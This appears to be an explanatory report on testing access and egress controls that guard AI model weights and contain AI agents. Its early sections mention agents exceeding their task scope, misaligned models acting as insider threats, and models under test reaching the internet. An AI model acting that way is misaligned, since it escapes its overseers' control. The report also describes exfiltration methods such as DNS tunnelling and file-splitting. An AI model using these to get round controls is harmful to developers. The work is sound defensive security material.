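# Testing whether compute-access and data-transfer controls work in AI development infrastructure

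## What the controls are and what it means for them to work

Companies that develop AI models restrict who and what can use their computing clusters and what data can leave them. One reason is to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed out in a May 2025 security report that a thief could then run the model on other machines, out of reach of the company's safeguards and monitoring. The other reason is to contain AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and using tools. Developers give these agents access to real systems, and the restrictions keep each agent inside the environment its task requires.

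Engineers change these systems many times a day, so a restriction that worked in March may have stopped working by June without anyone deciding to remove it. Developers therefore have to test the restrictions repeatedly and know what a passed test shows.

### What the controls guard against

Thieves vary widely in skill and resources. Anthropic's 2025 measures targeted criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate espionage teams and insiders with little access, and excluded nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the most heavily protected AI systems, covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A control can work against the attackers Anthropic targeted and be nearly useless against an operation of that size, so a test result means little unless the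 tester specifies the attacker.

Insiders already have legitimate access. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secrets theft for taking confidential documents on AI chip technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Losses can also be accidental. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* traces a leak at Anthropic to a packaging error in a routine update.

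Agents are the newest concern, because an attacker can trick an agent into misusing its access, and an agent can also step outside its task when that is the quickest way to finish it. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to them. By the end of July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had got out onto the internet.

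### The places a policy has to reach

Development infrastructure means all the machines, accounts and services a developer uses to train, test, run and study its models. Its largest part is the training cluster, which consists of many processors joined by fast networks. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the systems around the company's own clusters at that time. OpenAI had built its research systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines and manages it. An identity service checked each login, a separate store held passwords and keys, and automated build pipelines enforced the expected configuration whenever the infrastructure was changed.

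But weights do not stay in the training cluster. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A working engineer would divide these environments more finely, roughly as follows.

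| Place | What happens there | A mechanism that can stop data leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Trains models and saves copies of them | Network rules on every machine that refuse unlisted destinations |
| Inference servers | Run finished models for customers and staff | A gateway that passes answers out and caps their volume |
| Notebooks | Researchers run code from a browser page and see results at once | Limits on browser downloads as well as on network connections |
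| Build runners | Assemble, test and publish software | A check of each package's contents before release |
| Cloud accounts | Hold stored data and the permissions to reach it | Storage permissions and company-wide rules at the cloud provider |
| Laptops | Staff write code and read results | A list of permitted programs, and software that watches for uploads |
| Outside evaluators' sandboxes | Other organisations test unreleased models | The evaluator's own network isolation, which the developer can require but does not operate |

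A sandbox is an environment where code or an agent runs without access to other systems. The main danger in an evaluator's sandbox may be that an agent reaches outside systems, with no model weights at risk. Anthropic reported that the evaluations behind its July 2026 incidents ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

The table's right-hand column is long because one written policy, "no connections except to approved destinations", cannot take the same form everywhere. A cluster stays on a network that the company controls, while a laptop moves between home, office and airport, and its owner needs the web. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same difficulty in the company's products for customers. One product uses a container on a server, another uses sandboxes built on different operating-system features for macOS and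 Linux laptops, and a third uses a full virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). The virtual machine contained the agent but also prevented customers' detection software from seeing what the agent did.

Thiergart and colleagues would divide the cluster. Their draft places every system that directly handles the weights in "weight enclaves", which run only tested and signed code. AI models can run experiments only in the wider research network outside the enclaves. The whole network has no external connections. This design reduces the number of places that hold the weights but adds another boundary to test.

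### Two families of control

A data-movement control is a machine-enforced rule on what data may travel from one place to another, by what route and how fast. Engineers call data that leaves a defined environment egress, and its unauthorised removal exfiltration. Operators usually start by blocking all outbound traffic, then permit exceptions through an allowlist, a list of the only destinations, programs or actions allowed. OpenAI described this arrangement in 2024. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists blocking outbound traffic by default on the company's clusters among the results of a security drive that began that April.

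An allowlist is weaker than it looks because a permitted destination may allow more than the list's owner intended. A storage service that a company uses also holds other people's accounts, and a rule that checks only the address will let data through to those accounts as well as the company's own. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about one of its products, and now treats each entry as permitting everything the destination can do.

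Other data-movement controls limit volume or require approval. An egress limit caps how much data can leave an environment in a given time. It suits model weights because they are so large. Anthropic explained in 2025 that a low enough cap makes it very difficult to remove them before someone notices. Transfer approval requires a person to approve any large transfer. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, transfers above the enclave's limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

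A compute-access control is a machine-enforced rule about which person, program or agent may run which work on which processors. Identity checks establish who is asking. Roles tie permissions to a job, so someone who maintains the storage system cannot also start training runs. Quotas cap the processor time an account can use. Two-person approval means that one stolen password is not enough to gain access. Under Anthropic's 2025 system, an employee who wanted access to model weights had to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's consent, and the permission then expired automatically. Such short-lived credentials replace standing access, which an account holds even when it has no work to do.

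The families of controls depend on each other. Someone who can run any program on a machine that holds model weights can write one that sends them out, and then only a data-movement control can stop the weights from reaching the internet. That control depends in turn on limiting administrative access, because an administrator who can edit the allowlist can change it to permit the transfer.

Both families include preventive and detective controls. Blocking a connection is preventive, while logs and alarms on unusual traffic are detective and of little use unless a person reads them in time. An egress limit does some of both, since it slows a theft and so allows more time to detect it. Testing a preventive control means attempting the forbidden action and seeing whether it succeeds. Testing a detective control also requires timing the signal and following it to the person who is meant to act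 on it.

### The claim to verify

A control works only if, on every route, it refuses forbidden requests, records them, reports them within a set time, and still lets permitted work through.

"Every route" is the hardest part because developers grant exceptions, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions can be vital for research, provided that other controls compensate, and in 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work. Each exception is a route where the general rule does not apply, so it needs its own test.

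Blocking, logging and alerting can fail separately. A firewall may block a connection without logging it, which lets an intruder keep trying unnoticed. NSA's *Capability 5.1*, part of a US government guide to network security, describes the full sequence, in which a device tries to reach resources outside its designated scope, the system blocks the connection, and an alert goes out. The guide also recommends logging every access attempt in enough detail for a later investigation.

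OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a real example of "a set time". The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning model activity. For the gravest alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because timing starts when the monitor flags the activity, a tester measuring how long an intruder would have needs to start earlier, at the forbidden act itself.

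The claim needs the clause about permitted work because an unplugged cluster would satisfy every other part of it. The clause also matters for security, because researchers whose ordinary jobs keep failing will ask for exceptions or find ways around the controls.

### Four kinds of evidence

The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards agency, involves checking whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". These are separate questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the next. In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, a NIST manual, Ross and Pillitteri (2024) distinguish examining a control, interviewing the people responsible for it, and testing it. They define testing as exercising the control under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its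 expected behaviour. It helps to separate four kinds of evidence for the controls described here.

The weakest claim about a control is that its setting exists. A person can check this by looking for the rule in the configuration, and software can do the same for thousands of machines. The check is easy, but it shows only what the configuration contains.

In a functional test, the tester attempts a permitted or forbidden action and checks that the control allows or refuses it, records it and reports it as intended.

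A scale test checks whether the control acts on every machine and route that it should cover, and whether it still acts under full production load. Two failures show up mainly in scale tests. The first is drift, in which a system's actual settings gradually depart from the intended ones. The second is failing open, in which a control lets traffic or work through when it breaks or becomes overloaded. Engineers sometimes arrange this on purpose so that a fault in a security tool will not halt a costly training run. A scale test is measured by its coverage, the share of machines, routes, identities and data types on which someone has tried the control. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* grades coverage from a representative sample up to a "sufficiently large" one. A thief needs only one misconfigured machine, and a representative sample is poor at finding it, though good at estimating how common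 a fault is.

An adversarial test checks whether the control withstands a determined opponent. A skilled person or model searches for any way past it, without a fixed script.

Ross and Pillitteri use the term assurance case for a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true. An assurance case for these controls needs all four kinds of evidence, because each leaves something uncertain that another can establish.

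### An example: copying a checkpoint to a laptop

Suppose a researcher wants to study a model at home and tries to copy a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from partway through training, from a cluster to a company laptop. The researcher means no harm, but the policy forbids the copy. The second of RAND's five security levels includes storing weights only on servers, never on local devices. RAND also counts extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers bypass an organisation's main defences.

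An auditor who reads the cluster's network rules may find that they block all outbound connections except those to six listed destinations, none of which is a laptop. Reading the rules would expose a missing rule or a forgotten entry on the allowlist, but it cannot show that the cluster enforces them. For example, a Kubernetes network policy has no effect unless the cluster's network software supports such policies, and the policy file looks the same whether or not it does.

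For a functional test, an engineer makes a dummy checkpoint, a file of random numbers with the size and format of a real one, and tries to copy it from a cluster machine to a laptop with the ordinary copy command. The copy should fail, the log should record the account, file, destination and time, and the person on duty should get an alert within the time limit. The engineer then copies the dummy to storage that the policy allows, which should succeed. This test would expose a rule that isn't enforced, or an alert that goes to someone who has left the organization. It can also mislead, because if the laptop is asleep, the copy would fail even if the cluster's control didn't work. A valid pass applies only to the machine, account and command that the engineer tested.

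A scale test repeats the attempt from every group of machines, under every role and by every known route. It may reveal that the notebook page has a download button, that the cluster can write to a storage folder the laptop can read, or that a batch of machines set up from an old template lacks the rule. If the test runs while the cluster is saving real checkpoints at full speed, it may also reveal a logging system that drops records or an inspection gateway that fails open. The test will miss any route that nobody has listed, but a map of actual traffic can reveal more routes to test. In the NSA guide's scenario, such a map shows several connections that no one had approved.

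The adversarial tester gets the researcher's ordinary permissions and is told only to put the checkpoint on the laptop. The tester might cut the file into thousands of pieces small enough to pass for log entries, or ask an agent with wider permissions to move it. Each step may be allowed by itself. Thiergart and colleagues describe the same problem inside AI processors, where an attacker combines individually authorised operations to get data out, and they note that current commercial designs lack a mechanism to prevent it. If the tester succeeds, the developer has a specific hole to close. If the tester fails, the developer knows that one person with a given amount of time and knowledge of the system did not find a way. This is fair evidence that the controls would stop a colleague in a hurry, but poor evidence that they would stop an intelligence service.

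The steps can be simple. According to The Hacker News (2026), prosecutors alleged that Ding copied data from Google source files into the Notes application on a company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own Google account. These documents were far smaller than a checkpoint, so an egress limit sized to protect weights would probably not have detected them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that some of a developer's most valuable research methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The checkpoint test could pass on every machine in the company without providing any evidence about such losses.

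## Functional tests before 2024: attempting forbidden actions in live systems

In 2002 the US Congress required federal agencies to test their security controls at least once a year. In much of the work that followed, auditors read policies, interviewed administrators and looked up settings. A yearly check could not keep up with systems that changed every week, so over the next two decades security engineers turned to functional tests small enough to repeat often.

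### A duty to test

US agencies must follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and many companies borrow from it. An older version of its control SC-7(10), which Tenable's *Prevent Unauthorized Exfiltration* reproduces, required organisations to prevent unauthorised exfiltration but did not mention testing. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue's fifth revision, added a requirement to conduct exfiltration tests. The new version of the control applies to accidental losses as well as deliberate ones.

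NIST left the frequency of these tests blank for each organisation to set. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows the same blank in the High baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. Thiergart and colleagues reprint the control for AI developers without setting a frequency. On the wording alone, an organisation could choose "every three years" and comply.

NIST's CA-7 control, continuous monitoring, requires an organisation to decide what to measure, how often to measure it and how often to assess whether its controls work, and then to act on the results. NIST explains that "continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk, so a firewall that changes daily needs more frequent checks than a fence. An official with up-to-date monitoring results can rely on them when renewing a system's permission to operate, which reduces the need for a separate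 review.

CA-8, penetration testing, has skilled people attack a system within agreed limits on time and resources. An extension of CA-8 adds red-team exercises, which imitate a real adversary and may include deceiving staff. Adversarial testing of this kind costs too much to repeat after every change. An SC-7(10) test can be much narrower, using one machine, one file and one destination.

Narrow tests also catch controls that undermine each other. NIST warns that encrypting internal traffic can stop monitoring tools from inspecting it. It also warns that a network running both IPv4 and IPv6, the old and new versions of the internet protocol, may have gaps if its owners don't monitor both consistently. Each rule in such a network can look correct by itself, but attempting a transfer over each protocol would reveal the gap in minutes.

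### Scripted attacks and deliberate faults

A test that takes a specialist three days is impractical to repeat every week, so frequent testing depends on scripts. In 2015 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real intruders have used. Each method has a number, such as T1048 for sending stolen data out by a different channel from the one the intruder uses to control the machine.

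Two free tools turned the catalogue into tests in 2017. Atomic Red Team, from the security company Red Canary, is a library of short scripts that each perform one technique, usually with commands to undo the effects. MITRE's own Caldera installs a small program on a machine and sends it a chain of instructions, so Caldera can use a password found at one step to log in to the next machine.

Companies now sell this kind of testing under the name "breach-and-attack simulation". *HAVE* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of network attacks, describes how these products place agents on live infrastructure, run predefined attacks and report whether the controls blocked each one. *COHORT* (2026), which tests ways to harden networks, says some vendors now include AI assistants to sort the results and organise repairs.

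A pass-or-fail report doesn't reveal intermittent faults. If an overloaded logging system loses one alert in ten, a single test will pass nine times out of ten. *HAVE* therefore proposes repeating each attack many times under the same conditions and using the share that succeed to estimate the attacker's chances. This takes longer but suits alerts, where faults often come and go with load.

Engineers worried about outages developed chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing faults in a live system. Around 2010, Netflix engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's production servers at random during working hours, when staff were there to respond. To run a test, engineers choose a measurement that describes normal service, predict that it will hold steady, cause a fault in a small part of the system, and compare the result with the prediction. By 2025,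 Amazon and Microsoft sold fault-injection services to their cloud customers.

Security engineers can test a control the same way, by stopping the gateway that inspects outbound traffic and attempting a forbidden transfer while it is down. Under another NIST control, SC-7(18), a boundary device that breaks must not leave the system in an insecure state, so the transfer should fail. If it succeeds, the gateway fails open. ChaoSlingr, a tool that engineers at the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group published in 2017, similarly opened a forbidden network port so that its users could see whether anything caught it. A gateway that fails safely also stops permitted traffic, so engineers start with a few machines and keep a way to reverse the fault at once.

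### What testers found

CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published an unusually full record of expected and actual results. Over three months in 2022, its staff attacked a large infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. They began as quietly as they could, getting in through phishing emails and spreading across several sites undetected.

The testers then tried to get caught by carrying out 13 conspicuous actions, and they recorded which tools should have detected each one and how staff should have reacted. Ten drew no reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system. In the other three cases, the defenders isolated a machine that was harvesting account data, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a fake ransomware attack. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*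 (2024) covers a later assessment that also had a phase of actions meant to be detected.

The organisation ran regular penetration tests and spent money fixing the problems they revealed, and CISA's team found no easily exploitable service on more than three million internet addresses. But most of the organisation's servers could send any data to the internet. The earlier tests had apparently concentrated on keeping intruders out.

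The U.S. Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) describes a second test, in which the office's staff spent a week trying to take fictitious personal records out of an important cloud system. They used an ordinary account on a virtual machine inside the system, installed no extra tools, and sent the records in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 by well-known methods. The department had data loss prevention software, which is meant to detect and block sensitive content in outgoing traffic. In more than 100 attempts, the software blocked nothing and no analyst noticed, even though the testers intended the last attempt to set off an alarm. Over 30 million records left the system.

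The testers also tried dozens of times to contact known malicious sites, and the network blocked every attempt. Anyone who tested only those connections would have concluded that the outbound controls worked.

The inspectors attacked a copy of the system to avoid disrupting anyone's work. Their result applies to the real system only if the copy had the same controls, as they reported it did. Their office had made recommendations on cloud services in 2015 and closed them after the department reported its fixes, but later found that some of the problems remained. This time, the office would close its main recommendation only after a successful retest.

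Two organisations are too few to show how common such failures are, and independent research adds little evidence. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, identifies evaluation in continuously operating enterprises as the field's largest gap, because studies of detection use standard datasets, synthetic attacks and simulated traffic. The large counts of such failures come from companies that sell the tests.

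One of these vendors, Picus Security, analysed more than 338 million simulations that its customers ran in live systems in the first half of 2026. According to *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026), the customers' controls prevented 69% of simulated attacks, logged 58% and raised alerts for 14%. They prevented only 7% of attempts to take data out, compared with 3% in Picus's previous annual report, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. Once the simulated attacker had a valid login, as an insider or an AI agent would from the start, the controls prevented 37% of its actions.

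Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports vendor figures in which performance problems accounted for 49% of detection rule failures and log collection problems for 41%. An organisation can therefore record an attack but receive no alert, because the detection rule runs too slowly or not at all.

The *State of the Breach Report* (2026) from SafeBreach, a rival vendor, gives data loss prevention tools a 70% block rate, ten times Picus's figure for exfiltration. The two numbers may measure different things. SafeBreach's covers one kind of tool, while Picus's covers how well whole organisations stop one kind of attack, including any attempts that no such tool inspected. SafeBreach also sorts every simulation into prevention, detection or a miss, whereas Picus scores prevention, logging and alerting separately.

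Both sets of figures come from customers who chose to buy a testing product and ran that vendor's scripts. Alarming results also help both companies sell their products. The figures are decent evidence that, in practice, a system can succeed at one of blocking, logging and alerting while failing at another, but they are poor evidence of how likely any particular developer is to stop a theft.

### One test from start to finish

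Suppose an AI developer lets the machines in its training cluster connect only to approved internet addresses, and a tester wants to know whether the rule stops an ordinary web upload.

The tester first gets permission. NIST expects all parties to agree on rules of engagement before a penetration test begins, and a functional test in a live system needs a short version of those rules. These rules list the machines, the hours, the maximum volume of data and the people who can stop the test. The tester also writes down the expected results beforehand, because it is easy to misread an ambiguous log as the desired result.

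The next part of the test is the route, which consists of a source machine, an account, a program, a protocol and a destination. Changing any of these makes a different test. The destination needs the most thought. During the 2022 assessment, CISA's team found that the organisation trusted a block of about 65,000 addresses belonging to a cloud provider. The team got an address in that block from the same provider, and a compromised workstation connected to it. A test against a random foreign address could have passed despite this gap, so the tester should try at least one address that a stranger could rent from a supplier the company trusts.

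The test data has to be harmless but realistic. Data loss prevention software looks for particular patterns, so it may let a file of nonsense through when it would block real data. The U.S. Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General used a public web tool to generate records that the department's security software would accept as valid. For model weights, a dummy checkpoint is enough. The tester also puts a unique string in the file and its name, so that anyone who later finds the string in a log, a backup or an outside system can tell which test run produced it.

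The tester sets up a receiver and watches it, because an error message on the sending machine does not prove that nothing got out. Before the real attempt, the tester sends the file to the receiver from an unrestricted machine to confirm that the receiver works.

The table gives expected results alongside those of an invented run, much as CISA set out its 13 events.

| Step | Expected result | Observed result |
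|---|---|---|
| Send the marked file from an unrestricted machine | The file arrives, so the receiver works | The file arrived |
| Send it from the cluster to the unapproved address over IPv4 | The network refuses the connection and nothing arrives | Refused, and nothing arrived |
| Repeat over IPv6 | The same | The file arrived |
| Search the logs | Both attempts appear, with time, account, machine and destination | The IPv4 entry had no account name, and the IPv6 attempt left no entry |
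| Wait for an alert | The engineer on duty receives one within 15 minutes | An alert for the IPv4 attempt went to a former employee's address after six minutes |
| Follow the human response | The engineer identifies the machine and program, then isolates the machine or calls its owner | Nobody responded |
| Send the same file to approved storage | It arrives at normal speed and raises no alarm | It arrived normally |
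| Clean up | The files, test account and receiver are gone, and the rules match a copy saved before the test | One temporary firewall rule remained, and the tester removed it |

The full table shows an open route, an incomplete log and an alert that nobody reads, all of which would be lost if the second row were summarized as "blocked". Different teams will probably have to fix these faults. The tester reports the IPv6 route before finishing the test because someone else could be using it.

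The permitted transfer uses the same file, account and program as the forbidden one, so only the destination differs. If it also fails, the refusal in the second row may have had nothing to do with the rule. Repeating every test in the table after a repair would also show whether a hasty fix had blocked researchers' legitimate work. For example, an engineer who closes the IPv6 route by turning off IPv6 might cut the cluster off from its own storage.

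Cleaning up is part of the test because a forgotten test account or firewall exception could help a real intruder. CISA's team gave an account extra rights to reach one workstation, then removed those rights and deleted the policy it had created.

The team then repeats the test after every change that could affect its result, such as a new firewall rule, a new machine template, an upgrade to the network software or a different duty roster. The test also runs on a schedule to catch drift. Software can run every part of the test except the human response in a few minutes. Testing whether someone responds to an alert takes up that person's attention, so teams have reason to test that part less often. The test's coverage depends on how many machines and routes it includes.

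Some organisations would prefer not to run these tests on live systems. NSA's guide recommends running functional tests in a replica of the production environment where practical. It is sensible to try a new script in the replica first, since it might break something, and then run it in production. The production run is still needed because the two environments differ as soon as someone changes one and not the other, and the duty roster and real load are hard to copy.

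### How a passed test can mislead

A test gives false assurance when it faces different controls than a thief would. Sometimes the security team causes this by treating test traffic as a special case. For example, someone may write an exception for the test because antivirus software keeps deleting the simulation program or an engineer is tired of the alerts. A team may also respond to a failed test by blocking the receiver's address, so every later run passes even though data can still be sent to the rest of the internet.

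Testers can avoid this by starting from an ordinary machine, using programs already on it and changing the receiver's address between runs. They should also search the rules for anything that names the test. NIST's SC-7(4) helps here because it requires organisations to record the reason for each exception to their traffic rules and its expected duration, and to remove exceptions that are no longer justified. Testing this way produces more alerts, takes some hours of rewriting scripts, and occasionally causes the security software to isolate a machine while a researcher needs it.

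Test accounts cause subtler errors. If an account lacks permission to open the file, the tester may record a blocked transfer even though the network rule was never tested. An administrator's account may set off alarms that an ordinary researcher's would not. An account that follows the written policy exactly can also mislead, because real users may have more access than the policy allows. CISA, for example, found several standard users with administrator rights on critical servers. It is better to copy a real employee's permissions and check the logs to confirm which control refused the request. Each extra role requires another run, and each test account adds a login that someone could steal, so its permissions should expire when the run ends.

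Defenders who recognise a test stop behaving normally. If the same file leaves the same machine every Tuesday at ten, the engineer on duty will either ignore the alert or handle it with unusual care, so the measured response time won't show how quickly they would respond to a real incident. Testers can avoid this by varying the time, machine and file name and by telling very few people. In its 2022 assessment, CISA agreed some of the details with only certain staff at the organisation being assessed.

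Engineers who aren't told about a test spend hours on a false emergency, and one of them might stop an expensive training run. Someone who knows about the test therefore has to be reachable throughout, to say quickly whether the test caused an alert. That person also helps keep the engineers from dismissing a real intruder as part of the test. In an assessment called SILENTSHIELD, CISA went through events with the defenders to separate its own activity from everything else. The remaining events were either unexpected network behaviour or possibly a real adversary.

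Finally, scripts repeat known methods. A defender can pass the test by recognising the script's file or address, and a thief who changes either will get through. During SILENTSHIELD, CISA showed the organisation how certain techniques had evaded detections that relied on known indicators, and proposed new detections based on behaviour. A tester can easily check for the same weakness by changing the script's encoding, file size or protocol and running it again.

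However, constantly varying the tests makes their results hard to compare. *COHORT* uses the same attacker before and after each repair and excludes attackers who adapt, so that any improvement is due to the repair. A developer needs a fixed set of scripts to make that comparison and a changing set to look for new ways around the controls. Software can run the fixed set after every change to the system, but the changing set needs skilled people. CISA's team spent three months on a single organisation.

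## Testing at scale before 2024: coverage, configuration proofs and load

In a network of a thousand machines, there are 999,000 combinations of sender and receiver to test, and different ports, accounts and file types add more. That is too many to test by hand, and cloud operators were running far larger networks by the 2010s. The most powerful testing method they adopted does not send any traffic.

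### Proving what the settings allow

Firewall rules, routing tables and access policies have fixed meanings, so software can translate them into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then check every possible connection at once.

| Machine | Route to the internet | What its firewall lets out |
|---|---|---|
| Training machine | No | Everything |
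| Notebook server | Yes | Connections to internal addresses |
| Build runner | Yes | Connections to internal addresses, and to any address on port 53 |

A packet reaches the internet only if the sending machine has a route there and its firewall permits the packet. To answer the question "can any machine here reach the internet?", the solver searches for a machine, an outside address and a port that meet both conditions. The training machine has no route to any outside address. The notebook server has a route, but its firewall permits only internal addresses. The build runner meets both conditions for an outside address such as 198.51.100.7 on port 53, which carries the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The solver returns this packet as a counterexample, and an engineer can try sending it.

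Suppose the engineer then restricts the build runner's lookups to the company's own name server. This time the solver finds no packet that meets the conditions, which proves that none exists. The proof covers three machines, about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and 65,536 ports, or more than 800 trillion combinations. Testing them individually at a million a second would take almost 27 years. The solver is fast because it can eliminate whole ranges in one step, as it did with the training machine.

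Real networks are harder to analyse because routers work out their routes by exchanging messages, so one router's behaviour depends on its neighbours' settings. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) presented Batfish, a free tool that reads a whole network's configuration files, calculates how the network would forward traffic, and checks the result before anyone applies the files. In tests on two large university networks whose operators knew of no faults, Batfish found many, and the operators confirmed most of them as errors.

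As a standard check, Batfish verifies that identical packets either all arrive or are all dropped, whichever path they take. This matters for a forbidden transfer because one path may have a block that another lacks. A tester who tries the transfer once might happen to use the blocked path and record a pass. Batfish can also recalculate the network with a link down, and Fogel and colleagues did this for every possible failure of a single interface, which meant 199 cases in one university's network. This can reveal a backup path with no block, which no functional test would find while the main path was working.

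Customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), write policies that set out who may do what with which data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that turns these policies into formulas and checks them with a solver. In the paper's example, a policy lets everyone read a folder of course files but denies students the exam answers. Because the denial covers only students, any stranger can read the answers. Zelkova can find this fault by comparing the policy with a second one that sets the intended limit, and searching for a request that the first allows and the second forbids. An AI developer could set the limit "only these two accounts may read checkpoints" and check every storage policy against it.

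Some AWS customers had been searching their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a folder to everyone. Backes and colleagues point out that this can give wrong answers because it ignores how a policy's statements interact. Listing every possible request was infeasible. Their tool, Zelkova, uses automated reasoning to analyze policies, and it answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds.

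It checked one policy at a time, though, and AWS combines several policies when it decides on a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role in one account that requests a file in another. The file owner's policy grants access to the role's account without mentioning the role, and that account's administrator has passed the permission on to the role. Anyone who checked the owner's policy alone would conclude that AWS refuses the request, but AWS allows it. A developer with researchers, weights and outside partners in separate cloud accounts could have many such arrangements.

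The newer tool by Barnett and colleagues models the policies together and handles about two million requests a week inside Amazon. One security team's software uses it to list everyone who can reach sensitive customer data. Another internal tool checks whether changes to organisation-wide rules would grant access that should never exist or remove access that applications need, before the changes take effect. Customers have a related service, Access Analyzer. AWS (2025) added a daily check to it that shows who inside an organisation can reach selected storage and databases.

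Network proofs are also in everyday use. Amazon's Tiros, published in 2019, is a logical model of AWS networks. According to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, it underlies Reachability Analyzer, which customers use to check whether one machine can reach another. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft has used SecGuru to check access rules in its Azure cloud since 2013. Microsoft Research's *Network verification* lists another tool that checks forwarding in all the company's data centres, using more than five billion solver queries a day.

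*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) applied such checks to 152 networks at a large cloud provider and found 120 violations, some of them potentially serious security holes. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish now analyses networks with thousands of devices in minutes. An operator can therefore run it before every change.

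### Where the proofs stop

After the repair to the three-machine network, the build runner can send lookups only to the company's name server. But a name server normally forwards names it doesn't recognise to other servers on the internet. A thief could cut a file into small pieces, disguise each piece as part of a website name, and look the names up. The pieces would reach whoever runs that website's name server. The file would have left the network, but the proof would still be correct because no packet travelled from the build runner to the internet.

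Fogel and colleagues assume that routers do what their settings specify, so Batfish can't detect a bug that makes a router ignore a rule. Such a bug can invalidate a proof. Batfish can also miss errors that occur only under conditions the operator hasn't supplied, such as an unexpected route announcement from a neighbouring network.

Other gaps come from features that the model leaves out. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the tool sends no packets and considers only IPv4 addresses, so it would have missed the open IPv6 route in the invented training-cluster test described earlier. It also doesn't support firewall rules based on lists of domain names, a serious limitation for anyone whose allowlist consists of them. The tool displays a notice for rules it can't handle, so somebody has to read the notices before trusting the result.

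A model can also be wrong about features it does include. Most of Brown and colleagues' errors came from router behaviour that the manufacturers had never documented, rather than from the differences between software versions that they had expected to cause trouble. For example, a router's settings may refer to an undefined filter, and the manual may not explain what the router does then. By 2019 they were running odd configurations like this in an emulator to see how the software behaved.

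Barnett and colleagues tested their model against the program that makes AWS's actual access decisions. They generated about 1,500 cases, covering the ways different types of policy can each allow or deny a request. The model and the real program gave the same result in every case. A third program, written from AWS's public documentation, failed to capture two unusual cases, so an engineer who read the documentation carefully could still have predicted the wrong result. AWS has since changed the documentation.

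A developer can make the same kind of comparison by running a few functional tests on routes that the proof rules out. If a transfer gets through, an assumption in the model is wrong, and every other proof that depends on it needs to be rechecked.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Testing every combination of four environments, five routes, four identities and three classes of data would take 240 tests. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) explain how to get useful coverage from fewer. They found that most software failures depend on one setting or on two settings together. In one NASA application, single settings triggered 67% of failures, and one or two settings accounted for 93%. Their method therefore covers every pair of values instead of every combination. In their example, ten tests cover all the pairs in 72 possible computer set-ups.

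The developer needs exactly 20 tests to cover every pair of the five routes and four environments, because each test covers only one pair. Each cell in the table below represents one test and gives the identity that attempts the transfer and the kind of dummy data it tries to move.

| Route | Training cluster | Notebook | Build runner | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web upload | Researcher, weights | Administrator, code | Contractor, notes | AI agent, weights |
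| Cloud storage | Administrator, notes | Researcher, weights | AI agent, weights | Contractor, code |
| Code repository | Contractor, weights | AI agent, notes | Researcher, code | Administrator, weights |
| Remote copy | AI agent, code | Contractor, weights | Administrator, weights | Researcher, notes |
| Name lookups | Researcher, code | Administrator, weights | Contractor, weights | AI agent, notes |

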